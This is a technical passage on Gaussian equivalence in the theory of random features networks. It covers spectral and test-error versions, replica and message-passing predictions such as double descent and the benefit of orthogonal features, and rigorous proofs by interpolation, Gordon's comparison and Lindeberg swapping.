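Kanazawa (2026), in *Widely Linear Gaussian Equivalence for Complex Random Features*, observes that the term "Gaussian equivalence" has no uniform meaning in the literature. The claim has three main versions.

The spectral version of Gaussian equivalence is that the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/n have the same limiting distribution as for the noisy linear features, where Φ is the n × p matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs. Kanazawa proves this for networks with complex inputs and weights, where the linear approximation generally needs two terms, one for the pre-activation and one for its complex conjugate. Spectral results are most useful for ridge regression, because the trained weights have a closed formula in Φ. Even there, the eigenvalues alone don't determine the error, which also depends on how the labels line up with the eigenvectors.

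The version for outputs states that ν and a fixed number of student outputs on a fresh input are jointly Gaussian. It gives the test error of a student with known weights. It also suits one-pass stochastic gradient descent, because each training step uses a fresh input. Goldt and colleagues note that neither their theorem on outputs nor the random-matrix results implies the other.

The version of Gaussian equivalence that matters most for prediction concerns the training and test errors after the student has minimised its loss. It requires the Gaussian approximation to hold for all the weights that training might reach, not just for one set. Hu and Lu proved this version for convex losses, under conditions that a later section covers.

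"Gaussian equivalence" has an unrelated meaning in *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti and De Palma, 2026), where it means that a convolutional network with random, untrained weights converges to a Gaussian process as its number of channels grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The randomness there comes from the weights, with the inputs fixed, whereas here it comes from the input, and the weights may be trained.

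For a wide network of sign neurons with Gaussian weights, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs of equal length is proportional to arcsin(r), where r is the correlation between the inputs. The Gaussian process limit keeps this whole function, so it can still represent nonlinear rules. In the proportional limit, Gaussian equivalence keeps only the function's slope at r = 0 and the gap at r = 1 between the function and the line through the origin with that slope.

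### Where the idea came from

Engineers had long split a nonlinearity into a linear part and an uncorrelated remainder. Kanazawa notes the parallel with a decomposition that Bussgang introduced in signal processing in 1952. Gaussian equivalence added the surprising result that, in high dimensions, one can treat the remainders of thousands of features as independent noise.

That observation first appeared for kernel matrices, which hold the similarities between pairs of data points. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied n × n matrices with entries g(x_i·x_j/d) for a smooth function g, with n proportional to d. For data with independent coordinates of variance 1, x_i·x_j/d is close to 0 for different points and close to 1 on the diagonal. A Taylor expansion around 0 then works everywhere except on the diagonal, and the matrix is close to

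g(0)·11ᵀ + g′(0)·XXᵀ/d + (g(1) − g(0) − g′(0))·I,

where 1 is the vector of ones, plus a small correction to the constant from g″(0). If g(r) is the average of σ(u)σ(u′) for two standard Gaussians with correlation r, the three coefficients are κ₀², κ₁² and κ⋆², and the correction is the c₂ term from the feature covariance.

El Karoui remarked that the problem becomes "essentially linear", contrary to the usual reasons for choosing a nonlinear kernel. El Karoui also cautioned that vectors in these random models are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, which may not be true of real data sets. *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices* (Cheng and Singer, 2012) derives a cubic equation that determines the limiting spectrum for Gaussian data. According to Kanazawa, this result also covers discontinuous kernels, and the limit depends only on the kernel's linear coefficient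 and total variance.

In *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017), Pennington and Worah studied neural network features formed by applying an activation to each entry of the product of a Gaussian weight matrix and a Gaussian data matrix. They found the limiting spectrum from a quartic equation. For an activation with mean zero, this equation depends on the activation only through two numbers, κ₁² and κ₁² + κ⋆² in the notation here.

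They tested this by training the output weights to fit random labels, using a different randomly chosen activation in each simulation. The training loss matched the theory, which depends on the activation only through the ratio of the two numbers. The loss was lower when more of the feature's variance was nonlinear, so the nonlinear part helps a network to memorise. Péché showed in 2019 that the limiting spectrum is the same as that of a linear part plus independent Gaussian noise.

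Mei and Montanari extended the idea from spectra to test error. They calculated the full limiting error of ridge regression on random features with a Gaussian F and stated the equivalent noisy linear model explicitly.

At about the same time, Goldt, Mézard, Krzakala and Zdeborová arrived at the same replacement while studying how to model data that are not independent Gaussian noise. In their hidden manifold model, the p features σ(u_j) are the student's input data, and a lower-dimensional hidden vector x determines both the data and the label. For example, an image with thousands of pixels might depend on far fewer underlying quantities. The mathematics is the same as for a fixed first layer, so the same equivalence applies to both.

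The deep-generator paper by Goldt and colleagues extended the model from one fixed layer to many. They conjectured that data from a deep generative network can also be replaced by Gaussian data with the same covariances, although these covariances must be estimated from samples because κ₀, κ₁ and κ⋆ no longer determine them. They proved this for a generator with one layer. To test deeper generators, they trained students with two hidden neurons by one-pass stochastic gradient descent on the output of image generators pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The measured test error followed the Gaussian prediction throughout training.

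## What do the combined methods predict for a network with a random first layer?

Gaussian equivalence gives the test error of a random features network once its output weights are known. To find the overlaps of the weights that training produces, Gerace and colleagues used the equivalence inside the replica calculation.

The inputs, the single-layer teacher w*, the feature matrix F and the student's output ω are as before. The student minimises Σ_i ℓ(y_i, ω_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over its p output weights. The formulas below assume κ₀ = 0, which holds for odd activations such as sign and erf.

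### Where the equivalence enters

The replica method has to average exp[−β Σ_a ℓ(y, ω_a)] over one random input, where ω_a is the output of copy a.

Here Gerace and colleagues apply the replicated Gaussian equivalence: they hold the weights of all the copies fixed and treat ν and the outputs as jointly Gaussian. With sᵃ = Fwᵃ/√p, the covariances are

- E νω_a = κ₁ sᵃ·w*/d,
- E ω_aω_b = κ₁² sᵃ·sᵇ/d + κ⋆² wᵃ·wᵇ/p.

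The κ⋆² term appears even between different copies because all the copies see the same features, and so the same equivalent noise. The rest of the calculation proceeds as before, and replica symmetry holds for convex losses with a squared penalty. Three overlaps describe the trained student:

- m_s = s·w*/d,
- q_s = ‖s‖²/d,
- q_w = ‖w‖²/p.

The test error depends on them only through

m = κ₁m_s and q = κ₁²q_s + κ⋆²q_w,

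which Gerace and colleagues write as M and Q. The earlier formulas for squared error and sign error then apply.

Describing the student requires two lengths, q_s and q_w, because weight vectors of equal length can produce very different vectors s. If p is larger than d, there are p − d directions in which Fw = 0. Weight in these directions adds noise but no signal to the output on a fresh input.

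### Why the spectrum of FFᵀ matters

In the single-layer calculation, V measured how far the student's prediction for an example moves when it trains on that example. It now has two parts, V = κ₁²V_s + κ⋆²V_w, one for each part of the features. For squared loss the equations are

V̂_s = ακ₁²/(1+V), V̂_w = (n/p)κ⋆²/(1+V),

V_s = (1/d) Σ_t t/(λ + V̂_w + V̂_s t),

V_w = (1/p) Σ_t 1/(λ + V̂_w + V̂_s t).

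The sum in V_s runs over the d eigenvalues t of FFᵀ/p. The sum in V_w runs over the p eigenvalues of FᵀF/p, which are the same numbers apart from extra zeros. The denominator is the curvature of the effective training problem along one eigenvector. Changing the loss changes only the formulas for the hatted variables.

If the teacher's weights w* are independent of F, they have the same average size along every eigenvector of FFᵀ. The test error therefore depends on F only through the eigenvalues of FFᵀ.

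We can check these equations against the Gaussian covariate model of Loureiro and colleagues. In this model, the teacher sees one Gaussian vector u and the student sees another, v, which is correlated with u. Three matrices specify the problem: the covariance of u, the covariance Ω of v, and the covariance between the two. For a student with p inputs and squared loss, their equations for V are

V̂ = (n/p)/(1+V), V = (1/p) Σ_j μ_j/(λ + V̂μ_j),

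where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of Ω. Random features correspond to u = x and Ω = κ₁²FᵀF/d + κ⋆²I, whose eigenvalues are κ₁²(p/d)t + κ⋆². Substituting these gives exactly the equations above.

The covariate model also covers cases where the eigenvectors matter, for example when the teacher's weights lie mostly along the directions in which the student's features vary most. In this model, u and v can be the features of trained networks, as long as one can estimate the three covariances.

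### The error formula for ridge regression

For squared loss and linear labels, most of the variables can be eliminated. Let r = κ⋆²/κ₁² and z = (λ + V̂_w)/V̂_s, and let h be the average of t/(t+z) over the d eigenvalues of FFᵀ/p. The hatted variables satisfy V̂_w = (rd/p)V̂_s, and the equations reduce to one for z:

α = λ/(κ₁²(z − rd/p)) + h + (r/z)(1 − hd/p).

Then m = ρh, so h is the fraction of the teacher's signal that the student has learned. The test error on noisy labels is

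E = (Δ + ρB)/(1 − T/α),

where B is the average of (z² + (rd/p)t)/(t+z)² over the d eigenvalues of FFᵀ/p, and T is the sum of (t + rd/p)²/(t+z)² over the p eigenvalues of FᵀF/p, divided by d.

The formula is simpler with fewer features than samples and λ → 0. In that case z = rd/p and

E = (Δ + ρ(1−h))/(1 − p/n).

The numerator is the error of the best possible linear function of the features, and the denominator accounts for estimating p weights from n samples. The ratio diverges at p = n.

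When there are more features than samples, z stays above rd/p as λ → 0, so the first term of the equation for z vanishes. For Gaussian F, the equation becomes α = h + rh/(1−h), which does not contain p. So once p exceeds n, adding features no longer changes how much of the teacher's signal the student learns. It only reduces the noise in the student's output.

The table shows the excess error E − Δ for sign features with n = 2d, ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1. A student that always outputs zero has an excess error of 1.

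| Features p | Signal learned h (Gaussian F, λ → 0) | Gaussian F, λ → 0 | Gaussian F, best λ ≥ 0 | Orthogonal F, λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.28 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.942 |
| d | 0.48 | 1.144 | 0.723 | 0.827 |
| 2d (p = n) | 0.70 | Infinite | 0.560 | Infinite |
| 4d | 0.70 | 0.559 | 0.402 | 0.485 |
| 10d | 0.70 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.238 |
| 20d | 0.70 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.191 |
| Infinitely many | 0.70 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.154 |

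In the third column, the error rises to a peak and then falls again as the network grows, a pattern called double descent. A suitable penalty removes the peak, as it did for ridge regression on the raw inputs, and the error then falls steadily as the network gets wider.

Gerace and colleagues report that, for squared loss and Gaussian F, their formula reproduces the earlier result of Mei and Montanari. This is a useful check because Mei and Montanari used random matrix theory, which needs neither copies nor the replicated form of Gaussian equivalence. The check does not cover other losses.

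### The peak for logistic loss

For classification with squared loss, the peak is again at p = n, where the n linear equations for the p weights become solvable. With logistic loss, the student's outputs need not equal the labels, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero as soon as the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector puts every training example on the correct side.

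Gerace and colleagues compared the two losses with sign features, a sign teacher, n = 3d and λ = 10⁻⁴. Each test error peaked where the corresponding training loss reached zero. For logistic loss, the peak is at the separability threshold, which lies at a smaller p than the peak for the other loss.

The separation threshold depends on n/d. When n/d is close to zero, the features behave like independent random numbers and the labels like coin flips. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that separation then becomes possible at p = n/2. As n/d grows, correlations make the data easier to separate, so the student needs fewer features per sample. For d = 200 and n = 600, the squared-loss peak is at 600 features, and the logistic peak is therefore below 300.

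At n = 3d, with both the small penalty and the best one, logistic loss had the lower error at every width except in a narrow range around its own peak.

Gerace and colleagues caution that the peak and the good performance of very wide networks are separate phenomena, and earlier work had observed them separately. The formula above supports this for ridge regression, where the best penalty removes the peak but the error of a very wide network stays low.

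### Orthogonal features

Since only the spectrum of FFᵀ matters, we can ask which spectrum is best. If the feature directions are random and independent, the eigenvalues of FFᵀ/p spread around 1, so the features represent some input directions more strongly than others. If the d rows of F are orthogonal and have length √p, which is possible when p ≥ d, all the eigenvalues equal 1.

Gerace and colleagues found that orthogonal features always gave a lower error than Gaussian ones in both regression and logistic classification, and approached the wide-network limit with fewer features. The table shows the same for ridge regression. At p = 4d, orthogonal features reduce the excess error from 0.559 to 0.485. This advantage disappears as p grows because the Gaussian spectrum also concentrates at 1.

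Simulations at d = 256 and n = 2d tested this with two deterministic matrices, the Hadamard and discrete cosine transform matrices. Practitioners use both to speed up random features because they allow fast multiplication. The results for both followed the single theoretical curve for orthogonal features. Since neither matrix is random, this is good evidence that the details of F beyond its spectrum don't matter. Orthogonal features also made the data separable at a smaller p.

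### Features as data

The same formulas describe the hidden manifold model, where the p features are the student's input data. In this model, the interesting case is when p is much larger than d.

For p = 10d, erf features and sign labels, Gerace and colleagues found that the error with squared loss and the best penalty levels off at 0.0325 as n/p grows. The formula for p < n explains this value. With unlimited data, the student becomes the best linear function of the features, and its correlation with the teacher's pre-activation is √h. Solving for h at z = rd/p gives 0.990, so the error is arccos(√0.990)/π, or about 0.0325. The error can't go lower because the nonlinear part of the features prevents the student from recovering the relevant direction of x exactly.

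The error was much higher when d/p was large. When d/p was small, the student did well even with fewer samples than features, as long as n was at least roughly d. The number of hidden dimensions therefore matters more here than the number of input dimensions the student sees.

### Infinitely many features

In the limit p → ∞ after n and d, the network becomes kernel ridge regression. Its prediction for a fresh input x is

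k(x)·(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where the n × n matrix K contains the average feature similarity of each pair of training inputs, and k(x) contains the similarities between x and the training inputs. By El Karoui's approximation, K is close to κ₁²XXᵀ/d + κ⋆²I. The entries of k(x) are close to κ₁²x_i·x/d, without a κ⋆² term, because x is not a training input. Dividing through by κ₁² gives

(Xx/d)·(XXᵀ/d + λ_eff I)⁻¹y, with λ_eff = (λ + κ⋆²)/κ₁².

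This is ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty λ_eff. The equation for z gives the same answer, because d/p vanishes and all the eigenvalues t tend to 1. The nonlinearity therefore acts as a penalty r that remains when λ = 0. The value of r is 0.095 for erf, 0.363 for ReLU and π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571 for sign. It is infinite for the absolute value, since κ₁ = 0.

For sign features with λ → 0, α = 2, ρ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the earlier ridge equation for V becomes 0.571V² + 1.571V − 1 = 0. Its positive root is V = 0.533, so m = 1 − 0.571 × 0.533 = 0.696. The test error is

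E = (0.1 + 0.304²)/(1 − 0.696²/2) = 0.254,

so the excess error is 0.154.

Least squares on the raw inputs would have an excess error of 0.1 here, and ridge regression with the best penalty, Δ/ρ = 0.1, would have 0.084. The infinitely wide network does worse than least squares because its built-in penalty is too strong for labels with so little noise. The network would need λ ≈ −0.30 to reach the best penalty, but the training objective has no minimum for negative λ when there are more features than samples.

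Sign features suit sign labels much better. An infinitely wide sign network has an implicit penalty of π/2 − 1, which is also the best penalty for squared loss on noiseless sign labels at every α. The network therefore needs no explicit penalty, and its error at α = 3 is 15.0%.

Gerace and colleagues report a test error of about 17% for this limit with the best penalty, and about 16% for logistic loss. The 17% is probably the error of the widest networks they considered rather than of the limit itself, since the finite-width formula still gives about 18% at p = 5n.

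### Only the linear part of the target

A student equivalent to ridge regression on x can only learn a linear function of x. This also holds at finite p, because the equivalent features are linear in x apart from the noise. If the target is a linear function of x plus a nonlinear part that is uncorrelated with every linear function of x, the nonlinear part acts as extra label noise in the squared-loss formulas.

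Suppose the target has variance 1, half of it linear and half quadratic, and keep sign features, α = 2, Δ = 0.1, λ → 0 and infinite width. Then the linear part has ρ = 0.5 and the noise variance rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The test error is

E = (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.304²)/(1 − 0.696²/2) = 0.853.

Subtracting the real label noise leaves 0.753, of which 0.5 is the quadratic part. No amount of data proportional to d removes that 0.5.

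Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, used the replica method to study this effect for polynomial teachers. In one classification task, the label is the sign of an equal mixture of a linear and a quadratic function. A student that has learned the linear part perfectly has a correlation of 1/√2 with the mixture, so it still misclassifies 25% of fresh inputs. In their simulations with d = 30 and 10,000 features using ELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, the error dropped when n was of order d and dropped again only when n was of order d².

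The limitation comes from the amount of data as well as the frozen first layer. With infinitely many features, the network can represent quadratic functions, but n ∝ d samples are too few to determine the roughly d²/2 coefficients of a general one.

### What message passing predicts

Message passing gives the same predictions. Suppose we replace the real features by Gaussian vectors v_i with covariance Ω. Two lines of the earlier algorithm change because the features are now correlated:

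- Estimate the weights: b = Σ_i v_i f_i/√p + AΩŵ, where A = −(1/p) Σ_i ∂f_i/∂ω_i.
- Apply the denoiser: ŵ = (λI + AΩ)⁻¹b, and set V = (1/p) tr[Ω(λI + AΩ)⁻¹].

For squared loss, A = (n/p)/(1+V), so A and V satisfy the equations for V̂ and V in the Gaussian covariate model. In state evolution, b is a signal proportional to Fᵀw* plus Gaussian noise with covariance proportional to Ω. Computing m and q from this distribution gives the remaining replica equations, so state evolution and the replica method have the same fixed point.

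As before, the message passing algorithm can stop only where the gradient of the training loss is zero, whatever the distribution of the features. So if the loss is convex and the algorithm converges when run on the real features σ(f_j·x/√d), it ends at the trained network. By Gaussian equivalence, state evolution then predicts that network's error.

State evolution also predicts how fast the iteration converges. Once V has converged, each step multiplies the squared change in the weights by T/α, where T is the quantity in the denominator of the error formula. With sign features, α = 2 and λ → 0, this factor is 0.24 for infinitely many Gaussian features, 0.57 at p = 4d and 1 at p = n. The changes therefore stop shrinking at the interpolation peak, where the test error diverges.

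For ReLU features, one should subtract the mean κ₀ before running the algorithm. Otherwise the constant part of the features creates a very large eigenvalue, as the shifted inputs did earlier, and the iteration can diverge.

### Two uses from 2026

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, used these equations to ask whether a network can learn a rule and memorise exceptions at the same time. They label most of the training inputs with a sign teacher and the remaining fraction ε with coin flips, which stand for facts. They then test the student on the rule, using fresh inputs, and on its recall of the coin-flip labels.

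For squared loss and infinite width, the effective penalty explains much of what Farné and colleagues found. The best value of λ_eff for learning the rule is π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1, or 0.94 at ε = 0.1. The built-in penalties of erf and ReLU are lower than this, so either network can reach the best value with the right λ, as can a linear student. This is why they found the same lowest error for all three at α = 2.22, 20.8%, compared with a Bayes-optimal error of 20.1%.

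A positive λ stops the student from fitting every training label, so it fails to recall some of the facts. As λ → 0, the erf and ReLU networks recall all the facts, but their errors on the rule rise to 22.1% and 21.2%. An activation with κ⋆²/κ₁² = 0.94 would give both perfect recall and the lowest squared-loss error on the rule. A linear student can't recall all the facts at any λ, because with n > d it has too few weights to fit the random labels.

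The second use is weak-to-strong training, in which a large network learns from the predictions of a smaller one. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) trained a small random features network on the true target with unlimited data, and then an infinitely wide one on the small network's outputs. They calculated both networks' errors with random matrix theory instead of replicas.

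In their formulas, the small network's limited width acts like a ridge penalty. The small network's mistakes lie mostly in directions that the large network learns slowly, so stopping the training early lets the large network learn the target without most of those mistakes. If the target has variance 1 and the small network has error ε_w, the large network's error is at least ε_w². For example, if the small network's error is 1%, the large network's error is at least 0.01%.

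For ReLU networks and certain polynomial targets, Oliveira and Paquette show that early stopping achieves an error of order ε_w². This result assumes a form of Gaussian universality that they support with simulations but do not prove. Their setting differs from the proportional limit because the width of the small network can be any fixed power of d and the training data are unlimited.

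## Which of these predictions have been proved?

The predicted error curves for random features depend on two claims. The first is that the replica formula gives the right error when the features are Gaussian vectors. The second is that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones does not change the error. Mathematicians have proved each claim under its own conditions, so a prediction for a real random features network is proved only when both sets of conditions hold.

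### Interpolating to an easier problem

For a single-layer teacher and a Bayes-optimal student, Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula by adaptive interpolation. The method gradually changes the learning problem into one that splits into separate one-variable problems. There, the student is given a noisy measurement of each teacher weight and, for each label, the exact value of part of the pre-activation. The free entropy of this easier problem is the sum of ψ and αΨ, the two functions in the free entropy curve.

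Let t run from 0, the original problem, to 1, the easier one. As t grows, the labels depend less on the inputs and the extra information increases, at rates q̂(t) for the weights and q(t) for the pre-activations. Differentiating the free entropy in t and adding up the changes gives

E log Z/d = ψ(∫q̂ dt) + αΨ(∫q dt) − ½∫ q q̂ dt + remainder.

The remainder contains the difference between q(t) and the overlap of a posterior sample with the teacher at stage t. The Nishimori identity implies that this overlap concentrates around its average if the student also gets a vanishing amount of extra information about the weights. Setting q(t) equal to this average therefore removes the remainder for large d.

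The rate q̂(t) is still free, and two choices give a lower and an upper bound. If q̂ is constant, the right-hand side is at least the minimum of ψ(q̂) + αΨ(q) − qq̂/2 over q. If q̂(t) = 2αΨ′(q(t)), the convexity of ψ and Ψ implies that the right-hand side is at most the largest value of this minimum over all q̂. With the best constant q̂, the two bounds are equal, and their common value is the global maximum of the free entropy curve.

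Interpolation came from the study of spin glasses. Montanari notes that Talagrand built on Guerra's ideas to prove Parisi's formula, and that Panchenko later improved the proof.

Barbier and colleagues also proved the limiting values of the Bayes-optimal test error and of the error of message passing. The gap between the two in the ±1 perceptron is therefore proved, but the claim that no fast algorithm can close it is not. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues extended the method to committee machines with a fixed number of hidden neurons, under an extra technical assumption. The method depends on the Nishimori identity, so it does not apply to loss minimisers.

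### Gordon's comparison for convex losses

To train a single-layer student by minimising a loss, we can give each sample its own prediction z_i and use a multiplier u_i to force z_i to equal w·x_i/√d. Training then becomes a minimum over w and z, and a maximum over u, of

Σ_i ℓ(y_i, z_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + Σ_i u_i (w·x_i/√d − z_i).

The data matrix X appears only in the product uᵀXw. In the 1980s, Yehoram Gordon compared such problems with simpler ones in which ‖w‖ g·u + ‖u‖ h·w replaces uᵀXw. Here g and h are Gaussian vectors with n and d entries, so the simpler problem has n + d random numbers instead of nd. If the minimum of the simpler problem concentrates near some value, the minimum of the original problem is very unlikely to fall noticeably below it.

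Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, showed that this bound is tight when the problem is convex. The minimum and maximum can then be swapped, and applying Gordon's inequality to the swapped problem gives the missing upper bound.

We can solve the simpler problem almost by hand. The labels depend on X through the teacher's pre-activations, so one first separates the part of w along w* and applies the comparison only to the rest. Maximising over u then leaves a problem without a matrix: choose m, q and the z_i to minimise

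Σ_i ℓ(y_i, z_i) + λdq/2, subject to Σ_i (z_i − ω_i)² ≤ d(q − m²/ρ).

The ω_i are Gaussian with variance q and covariance m with ν_i, like predictions on fresh inputs. Training can move them towards the labels, but the total squared movement is limited by the squared length of the student's weights perpendicular to the teacher. Imposing this constraint with a multiplier 1/(2V) and dividing by d gives exactly the replica formula, without copies or the limit s → 0.

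We can check this with the earlier ridge table. At α = 0.5 and λ → 0, m = 0.5 and q = 0.6, so the movement allowed per dimension is q − m² = 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Fitting every label exactly requires a movement of α times the test error on noisy labels, which is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, equal to the amount allowed.

Loureiro and colleagues carried out this proof for the Gaussian covariate model with general convex losses and penalties. They assume that the covariance matrices are positive definite with bounded eigenvalues and converging spectra, and that the loss satisfies some growth conditions. Since the model includes the Gaussian version of random features, their result also proves the replica formula for those features.

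### State evolution as a proof

State evolution gives another proof for convex losses, provided that message passing converges to the trained weights. Bayati and Montanari proved this convergence in 2012 for the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The proof also gives the distribution of the individual trained weights.

For non-convex losses, Gordon's lower bound still holds, but the reversed argument that gives a matching upper bound in the convex case fails. Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues showed that a message passing algorithm reaches the lower bound whenever the replica stability condition holds, so the bound is tight under that condition.

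Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* that random matrix theory, message passing and Gordon's comparison lead to essentially the same equations for Gaussian inputs. The methods differ mainly in which models they can treat rigorously.

### Swapping one sample at a time

Justifying the replacement of real features with Gaussian ones requires a different kind of proof. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) used Lindeberg's method, which dates from a 1922 proof of the central limit theorem. They start with n samples of real features, swap them one by one for Gaussian samples, and bound how much each swap changes the minimum training loss.

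A single sample changes the total loss by an amount of order one. Over n swaps, these changes could add up to the size of the loss itself, so the proof has to show that a real sample and its Gaussian replacement change the loss by almost the same amount.

To compare them, remove sample k and train on the rest. Adding the sample back raises the minimum loss by approximately

min_z [ ℓ(y_k, z) + (z − ω_k)²/(2γ) ].

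This is the inner minimum of the replica formula, where γ replaces V and ω_k is the prediction for sample k by the network trained without it. The value of γ is nearly the same for the real and the Gaussian sample. That network's weights are independent of sample k, so a central limit theorem implies that (ν_k, ω_k) is close to the same Gaussian pair in both cases.

Up to logarithms, each swap therefore changes the expected total loss by at most order 1/√p. The n swaps together change it by at most order √p, which is negligible compared with a total loss of order p.

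Leaving the sample out is essential because the trained network's outputs on its own training samples are not Gaussian. Hu and Lu show this in a simulation with d = 600, p = 900 and n = 1,800, using tanh features and logistic loss. The deviation from a Gaussian grows as the penalty λ shrinks.

The central limit theorem also requires every weight to be small compared with √p. Hu and Lu prove that, when typical weights are of order one, the largest trained weight is very unlikely to exceed a power of log p. This rules out the earlier example in which only one feature had a nonzero weight and the Gaussian calculation was wrong.

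The argument so far covers only the training loss. To extend it to the test error, Hu and Lu add τ times a quantity of interest, such as the variance of the output on fresh inputs, to the loss. The derivative of the minimum loss with respect to τ, taken at τ = 0, is that quantity for the trained weights. Since the minima agree for real and Gaussian features at every small τ, the derivatives agree too, and so do the overlaps. This step assumes that the limiting minimum for Gaussian features exists and is differentiable in τ, which Gordon's comparison can show.

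### Dropping convexity

Hu and Lu's argument requires the minimiser to move only a little when one sample changes, but with a non-convex loss it may jump to a distant minimum. Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, use a proof that doesn't track the minimiser. They interpolate between the two feature matrices, taking sin(t) times the real one plus cos(t) times the Gaussian one, and replace the minimum loss with a smooth approximation. They then bound the approximation's derivative in t, which is an average over a Gibbs distribution.

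The table compares the two theorems for random features with Gaussian inputs, where n, d and p grow in proportion. In both theorems, the typical weight is of order one.

| Condition | Hu and Lu | Saeed and Montanari |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Odd, with three bounded derivatives | Mean zero, with three bounded derivatives |
| Loss | Convex and smooth, such as squared or logistic | May be non-convex; continuous, with limits on its growth |
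| Penalty | Strongly convex and smooth | Any locally Lipschitz function |
| Feature directions | Independent Gaussian vectors | Independent and uniform on a sphere |
| Individual weights | Proved to be small | Restricted to at most order p^(1/2 − a) for some a > 0 |
| Result | Training and test error | Training error; test error under further conditions |

For example, with p = 10,000 and a = 0.1, Saeed and Montanari's condition allows a single weight to be as large as about 40 times a constant. The restriction matters less when p exceeds n by a fixed factor and there is no penalty, because they show that if some minimiser has bounded length, there is also one with small individual weights.

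They also show that some such condition is necessary. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1 at random, and the loss is zero only when the output is exactly ±1. A student that puts all its weight on one feature has zero loss on every sample. With Gaussian features, no weight vector of the same length does nearly as well once n/p is large. Saeed and Montanari's main theorem implies that the equivalence can fail essentially only when the best weights lie in directions where the output is not Gaussian.

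Even if the minimum training loss is the same for both kinds of features, the test errors can differ, because many weight vectors may fit the data equally well. For networks that can fit all the labels, Saeed and Montanari prove that, under regularity conditions on the Gaussian model, both kinds of features give the same lowest test error and the same highest test error among near-perfect fits. A training algorithm may reach a test error anywhere between the two. Saeed and Montanari also prove that the minimiser's test error is the same for both kinds of features if, for example, the loss is convex with a strongly convex penalty, or all near-minimisers of the Gaussian problem have the same test error.

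One simulation used tanh features and the non-convex loss (y − tanh ω)², with n = 200 and d = 100. The training and test errors agreed very closely with those of the Gaussian model.

### What the conditions leave out

Hu and Lu's theorem, combined with that of Loureiro and colleagues, proves the replica prediction for the test error of a tanh or erf network with Gaussian feature directions, noiseless labels, logistic loss and a fixed λ > 0.

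Several predictions from the previous section fall outside these conditions. ReLU has a kink and a non-zero mean, and the sign function has a jump. The orthogonal feature matrices that Gerace and colleagues tested are not Gaussian, and their columns are not independent. Hu and Lu regard the restriction to odd activations as a limitation of their proof, and their simulation with ReLU features (d = 200, n = 600) agrees with the Gaussian model. They expect most of their technique to work for deterministic feature matrices with nearly orthogonal columns.

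The limit λ → 0 needs a separate proof because the penalty no longer keeps the problem strongly convex. When the data are separable, logistic regression converges in this limit to the maximum-margin classifier, for which Montanari, Ruan, Saeed and Sohn later proved Gaussian equivalence.

### Ridge regression without a swap

For ridge regression, Mei and Montanari's random-matrix calculation uses the actual features directly, so it proves both the formula and the equivalence. Their theorem covers ReLU. The same method can't be used for other losses, because they have no closed formula for the trained weights.

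The Gaussian prediction is also less sensitive to non-Gaussian data under squared loss, because the errors depend only on means and covariances. Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a ridge student on 50 samples with 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution. The test error matched the Gaussian prediction, although the student's outputs were visibly not Gaussian.

Existing random-matrix proofs cover only networks trained once, so Oliveira and Paquette had to assume universality for weak-to-strong training. They expect proving it to be a technical matter.

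### Non-Gaussian features without a Gaussian replacement

*An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization* (Zhang, Louart and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula for convex training that keeps the true joint distribution of features and labels instead of relying on Gaussian equivalence.

They imagine keeping each training sample with probability t and making up for the missing ones with a quadratic term and a single random Gaussian vector. At t = 1 this is the original problem, and at t = 0 only the Gaussian vector is random. They choose the coefficients along the path, as in adaptive interpolation, to keep the main statistics of the trained weights constant.

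For a fixed fresh feature vector φ, the output is then approximately μ·φ plus independent Gaussian noise as the training set varies at random, where μ is the average trained weight vector, suitably scaled. Gaussian equivalence is the special case in which μ·φ and the teacher's pre-activation are close to jointly Gaussian.

The main condition is a Poincaré inequality, which requires the variance of any smooth function of a sample to be at most a constant times its average squared gradient. Applying a function with bounded slope to a Gaussian vector produces data that satisfy this, so mean-centered ReLU features appear to qualify, provided that the labels satisfy it too. The theorem covers logistic loss with a strongly convex penalty, and the Lasso. It does not cover squared loss, which would need further estimates because its slope is unbounded. Yaakoubi and colleagues had derived a similar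 formula for smooth penalties, but it depended on an unproved extension of Gordon's comparison to non-Gaussian data.

Loureiro and colleagues conjectured that Gaussian equivalence holds far more widely, for many data distributions and for feature maps that may be deterministic or trained. The equivalence fails in some settings, such as when n and p grow like d². Wen and colleagues proved a corrected version for that case.

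The table shows which of these predictions have been proved for networks with one trained layer. Wide networks with all layers trained need a separate reduction theorem.

| Result | Setting | Status | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal error, single layer | Independent Gaussian inputs | Proved | Adaptive interpolation |
| Bayes-optimal error, committee machine | Fixed number of hidden neurons | Proved under a technical assumption | Adaptive interpolation |
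| Error of a loss minimiser, convex loss | Gaussian features with general covariance | Proved | Gordon's comparison |
| Error of a loss minimiser, non-convex loss | Single layer, replica stability condition holds | Proved | Gordon's lower bound and message passing |
| Parisi-type formula for the best training objective | Single layer, replica symmetry broken | Conjectured | Replica method |
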